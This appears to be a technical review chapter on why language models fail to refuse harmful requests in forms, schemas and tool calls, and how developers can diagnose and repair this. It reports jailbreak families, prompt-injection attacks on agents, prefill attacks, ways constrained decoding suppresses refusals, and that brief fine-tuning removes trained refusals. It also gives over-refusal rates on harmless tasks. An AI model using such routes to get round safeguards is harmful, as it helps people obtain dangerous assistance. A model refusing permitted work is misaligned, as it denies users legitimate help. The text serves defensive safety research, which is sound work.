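$$P = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}_P|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}_P} \frac{s_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}_D|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}_D} \Delta_\ell$$

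Here $s_\ell$ is the harm probe's raw score at layer $\ell$, and $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of that score on training prompts. $\Delta_\ell$ is the change that the MLP at layer $\ell$ makes to the refusal evidence score. $\mathcal{L}_P$ and $\mathcal{L}_D$ are sets of layers chosen separately for each model using 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The scores have no universal cut-off, so a prompt's score is high or low only relative to those of other prompts in the same model.

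In the three models that Weng and colleagues plotted, harmless requests that the model answered had low $P$ and low $D$, and plainly harmful requests that it refused had high values of both. Jailbreaks that wrap a request in another task had the lowest $P$, and two other families had higher $P$ but weak $D$. A fourth family left $D$ close to its value for refused requests and succeeded less often. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused had higher $P$, and usually higher $D$, than harmless requests they answered, but their $P$ was still lower than that of plainly harmful requests.

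These two scores can't replace the plain request. A model that was never trained to refuse some kind of harm could have high $P$ and low $D$, just like a model with an unused safeguard. Low $D$ shows only that the model isn't moving towards refusal on this prompt.

Weng and colleagues also used the scores to decide which reminder to add to a prompt. For each of eight models, they trained a classifier on the values from individual layers to predict whether the request was harmful and whether the model would refuse it. The software added a safety reminder, a reminder to be helpful, both or neither, depending on the prediction. The table gives average rates in per cent.

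| Method | Jailbreaks answered | Ordinary harmless requests refused | Previously refused harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 95.97 | 0.00 | 88.73 |
| Safety reminder on every prompt | 30.45 | 2.90 | 85.24 |
| Helpfulness reminder on every prompt | 68.22 | 0.00 | 59.95 |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | 26.58 | 1.08 | 92.53 |
| Sentinel, $P$ only | 39.94 | 0.00 | 74.32 |
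| Sentinel, $D$ only | 37.15 | 0.26 | 67.47 |
| Sentinel, $P$ and $D$ | 35.17 | 0.13 | 55.72 |

Sentinel let through somewhat more jailbreaks than a constant safety reminder did, but it refused far fewer harmless requests. Using the recognition and refusal scores together worked better overall than using either alone, which supports the idea that they provide different information. Llama Guard 3 stopped the most jailbreaks, but it can only add refusals, so it can't correct a model that refuses a harmless request.

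The starting ASR is 95.97% because Weng and colleagues included only jailbreaks that had already succeeded against each model, so it doesn't show that nearly all jailbreaks work on these models. They also left out models with fewer than 50 successes. They chose the harmless requests in the last column because the model had already refused them. The useful result is that Sentinel stopped about 63% of the jailbreaks that had previously worked.

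This selection also makes the jailbreaks look easier to stop. The helpfulness reminder contains no safety instruction, yet it cut ASR from 95.97% to 68.22%. Some jailbreaks depend on exact wording, so adding almost any text may break them, and part of Sentinel's improvement may have the same cause. The table also leaves out jailbreaks that had originally failed, so it can't show whether a helpfulness reminder makes some of those succeed. Although the researchers kept versions of the same request together when they split the data, they mixed the families of jailbreak across the training and test sets, so the classifier was trained on every kind of attack in the test.

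A plot of average $P$ against average $D$ leaves out detail that is useful for diagnosis. ASR was 50.01% when the classifier received only these two averages, compared with 35.17% when it received the values from each layer.

### Three invented cases

The numbers below are invented. In each case, a developer tests 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same theme, first in plain chat and then in a changed version. The probes' training data contains none of these requests and nothing about this kind of harm.

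| Measurement (invented) | Secret tracking, on a form | False accounts, in trade jargon | Small-trade swindle, on a form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused in chat | 94% | 91% | 4% |
| Harmless requests refused in chat | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| Harmful requests refused after the change | 12% | 15% | 3% |
| Harmless requests refused after the change | 2% | 14% | 2% |
| AUC of chat probe, in chat | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
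| AUC of chat probe, after the change | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| AUC of new probe, after the change | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| AUC of text-only classifier, after the change | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The tracking requests show an unused safeguard. The model refuses nearly all of them in chat and few on the form, yet the probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones almost as well on the form as in chat. The probe also beats the text-only classifier by a wide margin, so alarming words alone don't explain its score. The developer should work on getting the model to refuse the harmful requests it already detects on the form.

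When requests to falsify accounts are written in dense trade jargon, the model stops recognizing the harm. It refuses these requests in plain language, but in jargon it refuses 15% of the harmful requests and 14% of the harmless ones, so its refusals no longer depend on harm. The AUCs of 0.56 and 0.57 are not clearly above chance, because the standard error near 0.5 is about 0.04 with 100 prompts of each kind. Before settling on this diagnosis, the developer should try other layers and confirm that the model can explain the jargon. If it can, the model needs training examples that connect this vocabulary with the harm.

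The swindle probably lacks a safeguard, because the model refuses only 4% of the plain requests. The high probe scores don't change that diagnosis, so the developer could have stopped after the first check. The developer can then check the training records and the written policy to see whether anyone covered this harm, or whether the company chose to allow such answers.

Real results will often be less clear. If the probe's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.75 on the form, the model would have lost some recognition and might also be failing to use the rest. The developer should then record a mixed failure and expect to need more than one repair.

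### Auditing without access to activations

An outside auditor can usually run the first two checks but not the third. If a model refuses a request in chat but answers it on a form, the auditor can report that the failure depends on the format and that a safeguard exists somewhere in the system. That safeguard might be a filter that covers only the chat window.

If the model answers even the most plainly worded request, the auditor can report that no safeguard works for that request in the tested deployment. If the model keeps answering across many wordings, the safeguard is probably missing, but a deliberate policy may allow the request, or a weak safeguard may exist that rarely takes effect.

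The harm gap can sometimes help show whether a model still detects harm, which normally takes a probe. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones on text with lookalike letters, so it was almost certainly distinguishing many of the harmful requests from the harmless ones. In the invented table, the 10-point gap for tracking requests on the form also suggests that the model still detects some of the harm. The harmless requests have to match the harmful ones closely, or the gap may reflect a difference in vocabulary or length.

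A model that answers every request on a form may no longer recognise the harmful ones, or it may recognise them all but still not refuse. The auditor can add a general safety reminder that doesn't name the harm and run the form again. If the model now refuses the harmful requests and still completes the harmless ones, it can recognise the harm in that format. But the reminder may have prompted the model to look for harm it would otherwise have missed, so this test can't show whether the model recognised the harm without the reminder.

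An auditor could send the paired requests to the developer and ask for the probe scores, along with the results for held-out categories and shuffled labels. Probing another company's open model wouldn't replace those scores. When Frank applied the political direction from Qwen3-8B to GLM-4-9B, it was almost perpendicular to GLM's own direction and had no clear effect on refusals. Without the developer's scores, an auditor who finds a format that removes all refusals can usually say only that the model has a safeguard in chat and that the reason it fails in that format is unknown.

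## Changing the output format so that refusal is possible

When a model refuses a request in chat but answers it on a form, the developer should first check whether the form allows a refusal, since many don't. If a list offers only harmful options, or a schema requires data in every field, the model can decline only by breaking the format, and constrained decoding makes that impossible.

The damage depends on what the schema restricts. Requiring JSON affects how the model writes but still lets it put a refusal in a text field, whereas a list of permitted values limits which answers it can give. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, draws this distinction in a study of models that choose between tools. *The Format Tax* (2026), which Lee cites, found that asking for a format lowered models' accuracy by about 3.9 points on average, and that enforcing it during decoding lowered accuracy by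 only another 1.6. Those figures don't cover tool calls, where the permitted list can leave out the right answer.

### A schema with and without a way to decline

Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers, includes a harmless schema that extracts a sales contact from an email and requires a value in every field. This invented schema does the same kind of job:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
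  "properties": {
    "customer": {"type": "string"},
    "phone": {"type": "string"},
    "product": {"type": "string"},
    "wants_callback": {"type": "boolean"}
  },
  "required": ["customer", "phone", "product", "wants_callback"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The schema works if the email contains all four facts. If someone submitted a recipe instead, the model would still have to supply a name, a phone number, a product and a true or false value for the callback. It could write "I can't help with that" in the customer field, but the software would save that as the customer's name. OpenAI's guide to its version of the feature, *Structured Outputs*, warns that a model may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the schema.

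This adapted version gives the model two valid forms to choose from:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "result": {
      "anyOf": [
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "status": {"type": "string", "enum": ["declined"]},
            "reason": {"type": "string", "enum": ["unsafe", "missing_information", "other"]}
          },
          "required": ["status", "reason"],
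          "additionalProperties": false
        },
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "status": {"type": "string", "enum": ["completed"]},
            "customer": {"type": "string"},
            "phone": {"type": "string"},
            "product": {"type": "string"},
            "wants_callback": {"type": "boolean"}
          },
          "required": ["status", "customer", "phone", "product", "wants_callback"],
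          "additionalProperties": false
        }
      ]
    }
  },
  "required": ["result"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The choice is inside a `result` field because OpenAI doesn't accept `anyOf` at the outermost level. A shorter repair would keep the original fields and let each one be `null` (no value), but a null could mean either that the email omitted the fact or that the model declined to supply it. Adding a `status` field would help, though the model could still mark an answer "declined" and fill in every detail. Two separate forms prevent this because the form for declining has no fields for those details.

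The order of the fields matters too. OpenAI's models produce fields in the order the schema lists them, so here the model must choose "declined" or "completed" before it writes any data. If `status` came last, the model could decline only after filling in the form, which autoregressive consistency makes unlikely.

The calling software has to read `status` before anything else. If the model declined, the software should not save a record, fill in a default value or resend the request with the old schema. It should use the `reason` field to choose the next step, such as asking the user for missing information or showing a refusal and logging it. The prompt also has to explain when to decline, or the model may ignore the new form or overuse it.

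### What an added refusal option did

Chen and colleagues tested the simplest version of this repair. Their English choose-and-explain questions had four harmful options each, and they added a fifth option, refusing to answer. The table gives the ASR (in per cent) on 300 questions.

| Model | Four harmful options | With a refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7 | 6.7 |
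| GPT-4o | 34.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0 | 64.7 |

For DeepSeek V3.2, one extra line in the prompt cut the number of harmful answers from 290 to 20. The more capable models chose the refusal option in most cases. This, like the effect of safety reminders on tool use, suggests that an existing safeguard was going unused.

Llama 3.1 8B chose the refusal option for only 2.0% of the questions. It refused in its own words, outside the options, for another 33.3% and gave harmful help with the remaining 64.7%. The drop in harmful help from 70.0% may just be variation between runs, which was large for Llama in the study's control experiment.

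Adding a refusal option only helps if the model gives it enough probability. In the earlier invented example of constrained decoding, a model put 96% on the first word of a refusal, 3% on option B and 1% on option C. Suppose the developer adds a refusal option, and the model moves half a percentage point from the 96% to that option. After rescaling, the refusal option has 11%, B has 67% and C has 22%. The model was very likely to refuse, but with a word like "Sorry", which the software still discards.

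Constrained decoding could also make Llama's result worse in a deployed form. Chen and colleagues let the models write freely, so Llama was able to refuse by answering outside the list, which it did 100 times. Constrained decoding would have blocked all 100 refusals and forced Llama to choose one of the five options.

The prompt's wording may also discourage refusal. It asks for the option the model thinks is "most likely", and a refusal isn't a likely answer to a question about method. Telling the model to choose the refusal option whenever the request is harmful would make more sense, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that. Their results for the refusal option also cover only harmful questions, so they don't show how often a model would choose it for harmless ones.

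They also didn't test the refusal option on their hardest questions, which were written in Chinese by three models, 300 from each. These questions produced far more failures than the ones people wrote. In the choose-and-explain format, GPT-5's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.7% on the human-written Chinese questions to 82.7% on the questions GPT-5 wrote, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 5.7% to 99.7%. The harm in the model-written questions may be less obvious. If so, a refusal option would help less, because a model has to detect the harm before it can choose to refuse.

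### Adding a safety preamble

A safety preamble is a short system prompt that tells the model to put safety first. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a two-sentence preamble and left the four harmful options unchanged. ASR fell from 34.3% to 1.3%, the same rate as with the refusal option. They tried the preamble only on GPT-4o, and Gupta and colleagues' results with tools suggest that reminders help some models much less than others.

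The preamble makes refusal more likely but doesn't add it to the output format, so GPT-4o had to refuse outside the four options. Constrained decoding would have blocked those refusals. A developer who enforces a schema also needs to include a refusal option. Using both the preamble and the option would be reasonable for a model like Llama, although the study doesn't report testing them together.

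Without constrained decoding, the calling software will receive a refusal as prose where it expects an option. Many applications treat this as a formatting error and automatically ask the model to try again in the correct format. The retry puts more pressure on the model to pick a harmful option. The software should check for a refusal first and retry only if the answer is malformed for some other reason.

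### Less room to answer, and fewer permitted answers

Constrained decoding can make a model decline less often even when the schema includes a way to decline. Lee tested this on harmless requests with three small Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters). Each request came with ten tools. For 200 requests, one of the tools was suitable, and for another 200 none was, so the correct answer was "None", an option included in every prompt.

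Enforcing a list of answers changes two things at once. It limits which tokens the model can write, and it ends the answer after a few words. To separate them, Lee gave the models identical prompts under three conditions. In the free condition, the model could write up to 256 tokens. In the short condition, the software stopped it at the end of the first line but didn't restrict its words. In the constrained condition, the model also had to write one of the ten tool names or "None". If $\text{acc}$ is the share of requests answered correctly, then

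$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = \text{acc}_{\text{short}} - \text{acc}_{\text{free}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{mask}} = \text{acc}_{\text{constrained}} - \text{acc}_{\text{short}},$$

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{length}} + \Delta_{\text{mask}}.$$

The table shows these differences, in percentage points, for the requests that the model should have declined.

| Model and language | Less room to answer | Restricted tokens | Total |
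|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 |
| 4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 |
| 4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

The total fell clearly in four of the six rows and rose clearly in none. But when a suitable tool existed, the constrained condition scored higher than the free one in all six, by 10 to 63 points. Constrained decoding made the models more likely to name a tool, even when they should have declined. Average accuracy across both kinds of request rose by 7.7 points, so a developer who looked only at that average would miss the loss on requests with no suitable tool.

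In the second row, the loss from having less room almost exactly cancels the gain from restricting the tokens, so a test that compared only free and constrained answers would have found almost no effect. Across the study, restricting the tokens turned 698 wrong responses into correct declines. Most of this gain came from making answers readable, since 545 of those responses had previously contained no readable answer. Lee concludes that the restriction repairs the form of the output but doesn't improve the model's judgement.

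Recognizing that no tool is suitable is different from refusing a harmful request, and these models are much smaller than most commercial ones. The effect was weaker in the 4B model than in the two smaller ones, so it may shrink further with size. Even so, the study shows that a model can decline less often when software forces it to choose from a list that includes that option. A developer should test the refusal option with and without enforcement.

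If enforcing the schema suppresses refusals, the software can let the model write freely and check the answer against the schema afterwards. This lets a refusal through, but the software then has to handle malformed answers and distinguish them from refusals. When the model answers "None", the software should run no tool, rather than falling back on the nearest match.

### Free text before the structured answer

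Another repair is to let the model write before it has to choose. Lee's results suggest that the benefit depends on the model, since when the models couldn't write first, the smallest lost 20 points in Korean and the largest lost almost none. For more hazardous questions, the best evidence comes from Epifantsev and colleagues, who found that Llama was far less likely to start a refusal when told to reply with only a letter. Chen and colleagues' questions don't test this repair, because their English prompt puts the explanation after the choice.

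A developer can put a short text field before `status` in the schema. Another option takes more compute because it uses two calls. The model first answers in ordinary text, as it would in chat. If it doesn't refuse, a second call converts the answer into the required form. The first call resembles the conditions in which refusal training works best, so it should recover some of the refusals that the form suppresses, though the developer has to measure how many.

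The software shouldn't rely on an objection in the text field to keep the data from being used, because a model may object and then fill in the data anyway, just as some models write a refusal and still make the tool call. The software should use the data only if `status` is "completed" and the text contains no objection. In the two-call version, the software must not make the second call if the model refuses in the first.

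According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a JSON field or tool input that asks a recent Claude model for its "reasoning" or "thinking" can itself trigger a refusal, because Anthropic restricts requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation or the supporting evidence instead. These refusals have their own category, `reasoning_extraction`, and the developer should change the prompt rather than retry. An auditor who counts them as refusals of harmful requests will overstate the system's safety.

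### Refusal fields and stop reasons

Some providers return a refusal separately from the structured answer. In OpenAI's service, a model can refuse even when the developer sets a strict schema, because the refusal doesn't have to follow it. The refusal arrives in a field called `refusal` or as a separate item of that type, depending on the interface. Developers who run an open model with an ordinary grammar don't have a separate channel for refusals unless they build one.

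Each Claude response includes a stop reason, a value that indicates why the output ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists `refusal` as one of these values. When a safety classifier refuses, the response still counts as successful and has this stop reason. If Claude declines in its own words, the stop reason is presumably the ordinary `end_turn`, so software can't detect every refusal from the stop reason alone.

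| Signal | Meaning | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: `refusal` field or item | The service refused the request | Show or log the refusal, and extract no data |
| OpenAI: `content_filter` | A filter stopped the answer, possibly partway through | Discard the partial answer |
| OpenAI: `length` | The answer reached its length limit | Treat it as incomplete, not as a refusal |
| Anthropic: `refusal` | A classifier declined the request | Discard partial output and read the category |
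| Anthropic: `max_tokens` | The answer reached its length limit | Raise the limit, and run no incomplete tool call |
| Anthropic: `end_turn` | The model finished | Check the answer for a written refusal |

Monitoring that counts only failed requests will miss refusals by Anthropic's models. Even in a batch, Anthropic marks a refused request as "succeeded", so the developer has to count refusals separately.

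A Claude refusal can also come after the model has produced some output. Software that displays text or runs tool calls as they arrive may act on an answer that a classifier then stops. It should wait for the stop reason before doing anything it can't undo.

The developer must also decide whether to try another model. Anthropic's classifiers sometimes stop harmless work, such as security research, and Anthropic offers an automatic fallback that sends the refused request to another Claude model. By default, the fallback picks a model based on the category of refusal. If the category has no recommended model, the refusal stands. A developer who writes their own retry code could easily send a harmful request from one model to the next until one answers.

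The fallback also complicates audits. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic may send requests in the same conversation straight to the second model, with no new refusal in the response. An auditor who doesn't check which model answered could attribute the second model's behaviour to the first. When auditing a single model, it's simpler to turn the fallback off and start a new conversation for every request.

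All these signals report a refusal after it has happened. They don't make a model or classifier recognize more harm, so a developer who only adds code to read them shouldn't expect ASR to fall.

### A tool for declining or escalating

If a model must call a tool, developers can give it one for declining, which tells the software to stop, or one for escalating, which passes the request to a person. Zenity Labs' *Enabling Safety in AI Agents via Choice Architecture* tests this approach. Zenity sells security software for AI agents, so it benefits commercially from attention to attacks on them, but anyone can add such a tool for free, and Zenity published its code.

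The trial used attacks that hide structured data in the input, rather than openly harmful requests from users. These attacks lead a model to put malicious content in a tool call or follow an attacker's list of steps. Zenity added a tool, labelled as safe, that the model could call when it noticed a problem, and ran more than 7,000 requests. Zenity reports 11 models but lists nine, three of them through two different interfaces.

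The safe tool reduced the risk of malicious content in tool calls by up to 70%. For attackers' lists of steps, the reduction averaged 70% when the safe tool was the only one available, and the model never called it for harmless requests. When the model had several other tools, the reduction exceeded 95%, but the model also called the safe tool for about 20% of harmless requests, which an application would then refuse.

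Zenity Labs also ran a control to check whether adding any tool would help. The models avoided the harmful action 80.0% of the time with only dangerous tools, 81.3% with a neutral tool added, and 98.7% with the safe tool. This supports the idea that the safety label matters, but the post gives no sample size for the comparison. The models usually avoided the harmful action even without the safe tool, which weakens Zenity's argument that they knew the action was unsafe and had no way to avoid it.

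Zenity tested the defence on attacks that had already succeeded. Some of these might have failed on a second attempt even without the defence, so the results may overstate its benefit, which ranged from none to complete depending on the model. Nobody has tested the defence against an attacker who knows about the safe tool, or checked whether a model would call the tool when its own user makes a harmful request.

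A model can make several tool calls at once, so the calling software should check the whole group before running any of them. If the group includes the decline tool, the software should cancel all the other calls. Otherwise the model could decline and send the file in the same turn. If the decline tool escalates the request, every call has to wait until a person decides, and a timeout should count as a refusal.

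A decline tool can also fail if the developer enforces an output schema. Lee describes a 2026 study by Li, Zhang and Lv in which a JSON schema stopped every open model tested from calling any tool. For Qwen models, the schema blocked the character that begins a tool call, and fine-tuning didn't restore the calls. The schema would block a decline tool too, so the developer should confirm that the model can call it under the exact deployment settings.

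## Retraining the model to refuse across output formats

Chen and colleagues found that a refusal option did little for Llama 3.1 8B because the model rarely selected it. A developer who wants to use that model with a form has to change the model as well, most directly by training it on refusals in the format where it fails to refuse.

### Training examples in the failing format

Chen and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B. They paired harmful choose-and-explain questions with refusals and fine-tuned the model on these pairs with LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

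Their first run used only harmful questions, and the resulting model also refused harmless multiple-choice questions. Every training example had the same layout and ended in a refusal, so "refuse anything laid out like this" fitted the data as well as "refuse harmful questions laid out like this". For the main run, they used 210 harmful questions with refusals and 210 harmless questions in the same layout, so refusing everything in that layout was wrong for half the examples. The table gives the results, in per cent, on 60 harmful and 60 harmless questions held out of training.

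| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on harmful questions | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmless questions answered correctly | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Harmless questions refused | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The number of harmful answers fell from 39 to zero. With only 60 questions, the 95% Wilson interval for the new rate still extends to about 6%. The gain in accuracy comes from four questions and could easily be due to chance.

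This pilot covers one model, one format and 60 harmful test questions, all in Chinese. The training and test questions share a layout and probably a style, since they seem to come from the same collection. The reported results don't show whether the retrained model would refuse in English, in the other six formats, or on the harder, model-written questions.

Llama already refused most of these requests when they were phrased as open questions. A few hundred examples may have been enough because they only had to extend those refusals to a new format. The model might need many more examples to refuse a kind of harmful request that it had never learned to refuse.

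### When training for a format weakens refusal

Developers often fine-tune a model to produce a particular format for reasons unrelated to safety, and this can weaken its refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on harmless data to write SQL database queries. Its score on that task rose from 14.9 to 99.1, but its rate of harmful answers to plain harmful requests also rose, from 1.5% to 15.4%. Gemma 7B's rate rose only from 1.8% to 2.8%.

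Since safety training concentrates on the first few tokens of an answer, Qi and colleagues limited how far fine-tuning could change those tokens. Their method multiplies the normal training push on token $t$ by a weight:

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t), \qquad \Delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{original}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta_t$ sets how strict the limit is. At the start of training the two models are identical, so $\Delta_t$ is 0 and the weight is 1. The weight falls as the new model's probability for a token rises above the original model's.

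They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has made a token ten times as probable as it was, the weight is about 0.02 when $\beta_t$ is 2 and about 0.89 when it is 0.1. Learning therefore almost stops at the second to fifth tokens but continues nearly unchanged at later ones.

With this limit, the SQL model gave harmful answers to 3.2% of harmful requests and still scored 98.5 on the task. A developer who fine-tunes a model to fill in forms should repeat the plain-chat test afterwards, because the training can create a failure in chat.

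### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues also tried to make refusal last beyond the opening of an answer. Their recovery examples, from 2024, each contain a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model sees the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to write the refusal from there:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

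In half the cases $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term pairs harmless instructions $x'$ with the answers $y'$ that the model already gave, to keep its other behaviour unchanged. Qi and colleagues used 256 harmful requests and set $\alpha$ to 0.2, so most of the weight went to the harmless examples.

Retraining made Llama 2 7B, which had already had safety training, much more resistant to attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer. When the attacker supplied the first ten tokens, the attack success rate fell from 51.5% to 2.9%. With 40 tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. An attack that searches for a disruptive string to add to the prompt still succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. The model's win rate on a general test of answer quality fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Someone who could fine-tune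 the model on harmful data could still break its refusals.

Lyu and colleagues later found that this protection weakens when the harmful text appears elsewhere in the answer. They compared three ways of training the same Llama model. The first used plain refusals. The second used recovery from a harmful opening, as Qi and colleagues had done. The third placed a harmful passage at 32 random points in a refusal, found the point where the model most strongly favoured continuing the harm, and trained it to recover from there. To find that point, they scored each partial answer $\tau$ by

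$$\Phi(\tau) = H(\tau) - R(\tau),$$

where $H$ is the average log-probability of the next harmful tokens and $R$ is the same average for the likeliest of four ways to resume refusing. The table gives the resulting ASR (in per cent).

| Training | 50 harmful tokens at the start | 50 at a random point | 100 at the start | 100 at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 80.4 | 80.4 | 84.3 | 85.8 |
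| Recovery from a harmful opening | 9.0 | 22.3 | 20.9 | 34.3 |
| Recovery from the worst point | 11.0 | 3.4 | 21.2 | 5.9 |

Training on the worst point protected the start of the answer about equally well and the rest far better. It takes more computation because the model has to score many partial answers for each training example.

These experiments all used free text, in which a model can break off mid-sentence and refuse. A strict schema may not allow that. In the schema with "declined" and "completed" forms, a model that has written "completed" can't switch to "declined", however well it has learned to recover. Recovery training is better suited to free text and tool use, where a model can usually stop after each call, than to strict schemas.

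### HARC and the link between recognition and refusal

If a model recognises harm but doesn't act on it, a developer can try to train on its activations directly. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from two directions in the residual stream, one associated with harmfulness and one with refusal. They found that prompts giving the model a persona suppressed refusal but left the harm signal in place, prompts rewritten to sound innocent suppressed the harm signal, and prompts that turned the request into a code-completion task suppressed both.

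The harm signal became strong again for the first two kinds of jailbreak while the model was writing its harmful answer, but it stayed weaker for code completion. The model could therefore detect harm in its own output even after failing to detect it in the request.

HARC, short for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling, trains on both the prompt and the answer. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosines between the model's activations and the two directions, which range from −1 to 1. For harmful and harmless prompts, the losses are

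$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is the level that both signals should reach on harmful prompts. Suppose $m$ is 0.3 and a harmful prompt gives $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.35$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.05$. The first term is zero and the second is 0.25, so all the pressure goes into raising the refusal signal. That is what an unused safeguard needs.

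A similar loss applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer. A third part of the objective keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones, and a fourth is ordinary refusal training. The software re-estimates the directions every 200 steps because they move as the model changes.

These losses raise both the recognition and refusal signals on harmful prompts and lower both on harmless ones, but despite the method's name, no term makes refusal depend on recognition. Still, Chua and colleagues found that the two directions became much more similar in the trained layers and the layers after them, so some link seems to form indirectly.

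They compared HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, a public set of harmful prompts with refusals plus harmless conversations. The table shows the results in per cent. The first results column averages three attacks written in prose, and the last gives the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions.

| Model and training | ASR, prose attacks | ASR, code completion | Harmless questions refused |
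|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 45.7 | 35.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 5.8 | 45.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HARC | 2.7 | 29.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 70.4 | 41.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 17.4 | 50.5 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HARC | 6.3 | 34.0 | 2.6 |

HARC's main advantage is that it makes the model refuse few harmless questions. Another method in the comparison had an even lower average ASR on Qwen, 1.9%, but it made the model refuse every harmless question in XSTest. HARC also barely changed general ability, with Llama's average over five tests going from 66.8% to 67.0%.

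HARC is weakest on code completion because it strengthens an existing signal, and these prompts produced very little of it. Adding direct preference optimisation cut Llama's ASR on code completion to 6.0% but made the model refuse harmless requests more often. For Qwen, the combination lowered ASR on code completion to 19.0% but raised it on the prose attacks from 6.3% to 28.3%, so more safety training doesn't reliably help.

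HARC also needs access to the model's weights, and anyone else with that access can undo it by training the model on about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues haven't tested HARC against attackers who know how it works.

### Training when to act and when to refuse

A model with tools has to decide at every step whether to continue. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) introduced MOSAIC, a method for training models to make that decision. At each step the model writes a plan and can add a safety check. It then calls a tool, gives a final answer, or calls a refusal tool that ends the run and records a reason. MOSAIC resembles adding a decline tool to the interface, except that the model is also trained on when to use it.

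The training data comes from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. Some tasks are harmful, some are harmless, and some can be done either safely or unsafely. Some tasks also include prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in the prompt or in a tool's results.

The model attempts each task four times, and a judge model compares the attempts in pairs. An attempt earns one point for each of the other three it beats and half a point for a tie. The full reward is

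$$R = r_{\text{align}} + r_{\text{format}} - \max\left(0, \frac{L - 400}{400}\right),$$

where $r_{\text{align}}$ is the score from these comparisons, from 0 to 3, $r_{\text{format}}$ is up to 2 points for well-formed output, and $L$ is the length of a turn in tokens.

Comparing whole attempts helps because two runs can end the same way after different steps. For example, one model may refuse at once, while another sends a file before refusing. A grader looking only at the ending might score them equally, but a judge comparing the full runs should prefer the first. Qwen2.5 7B refused 87% of harmful tasks after training with paired comparisons, but 79% when Agarwal and colleagues scored each attempt separately instead.

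The trained models were tested on benchmarks with different tools and tasks. The table shows results on AgentHarm before and after training. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a model gets with harmful tasks.

| Model | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% |
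| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% |

Only Qwen2.5 became clearly safer on this test. Phi-4 had been refusing nearly half of all harmless tasks, and training made it more useful but slightly less safe. Qwen3 improved more on another benchmark, where it completed 85% of ordinary tasks, up from 44%, and direct prompt injections succeeded 29% of the time, down from 46%.

The safety check seems important for Qwen2.5, since a version trained without it refused only 59% of harmful tasks. But after training, Qwen3 wrote a separate check on just 0.1% of turns, so the check can't explain Qwen3's improvement.

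Agarwal and colleagues also put GPT-4o and GPT-5 into the same loop without retraining them. GPT-5's refusals of harmful tasks rose from 0% to 91%, but its harm score only fell from 0.11 to 0.06. A model that scores 0.11 is already failing to complete most harmful tasks, so the original 0% probably misses refusals that it made in other ways. GPT-5 also refused 24% of harmless tasks in the loop, up from none. A developer who can't retrain a model can still try the loop, but has to check whether the model starts refusing harmless tasks.

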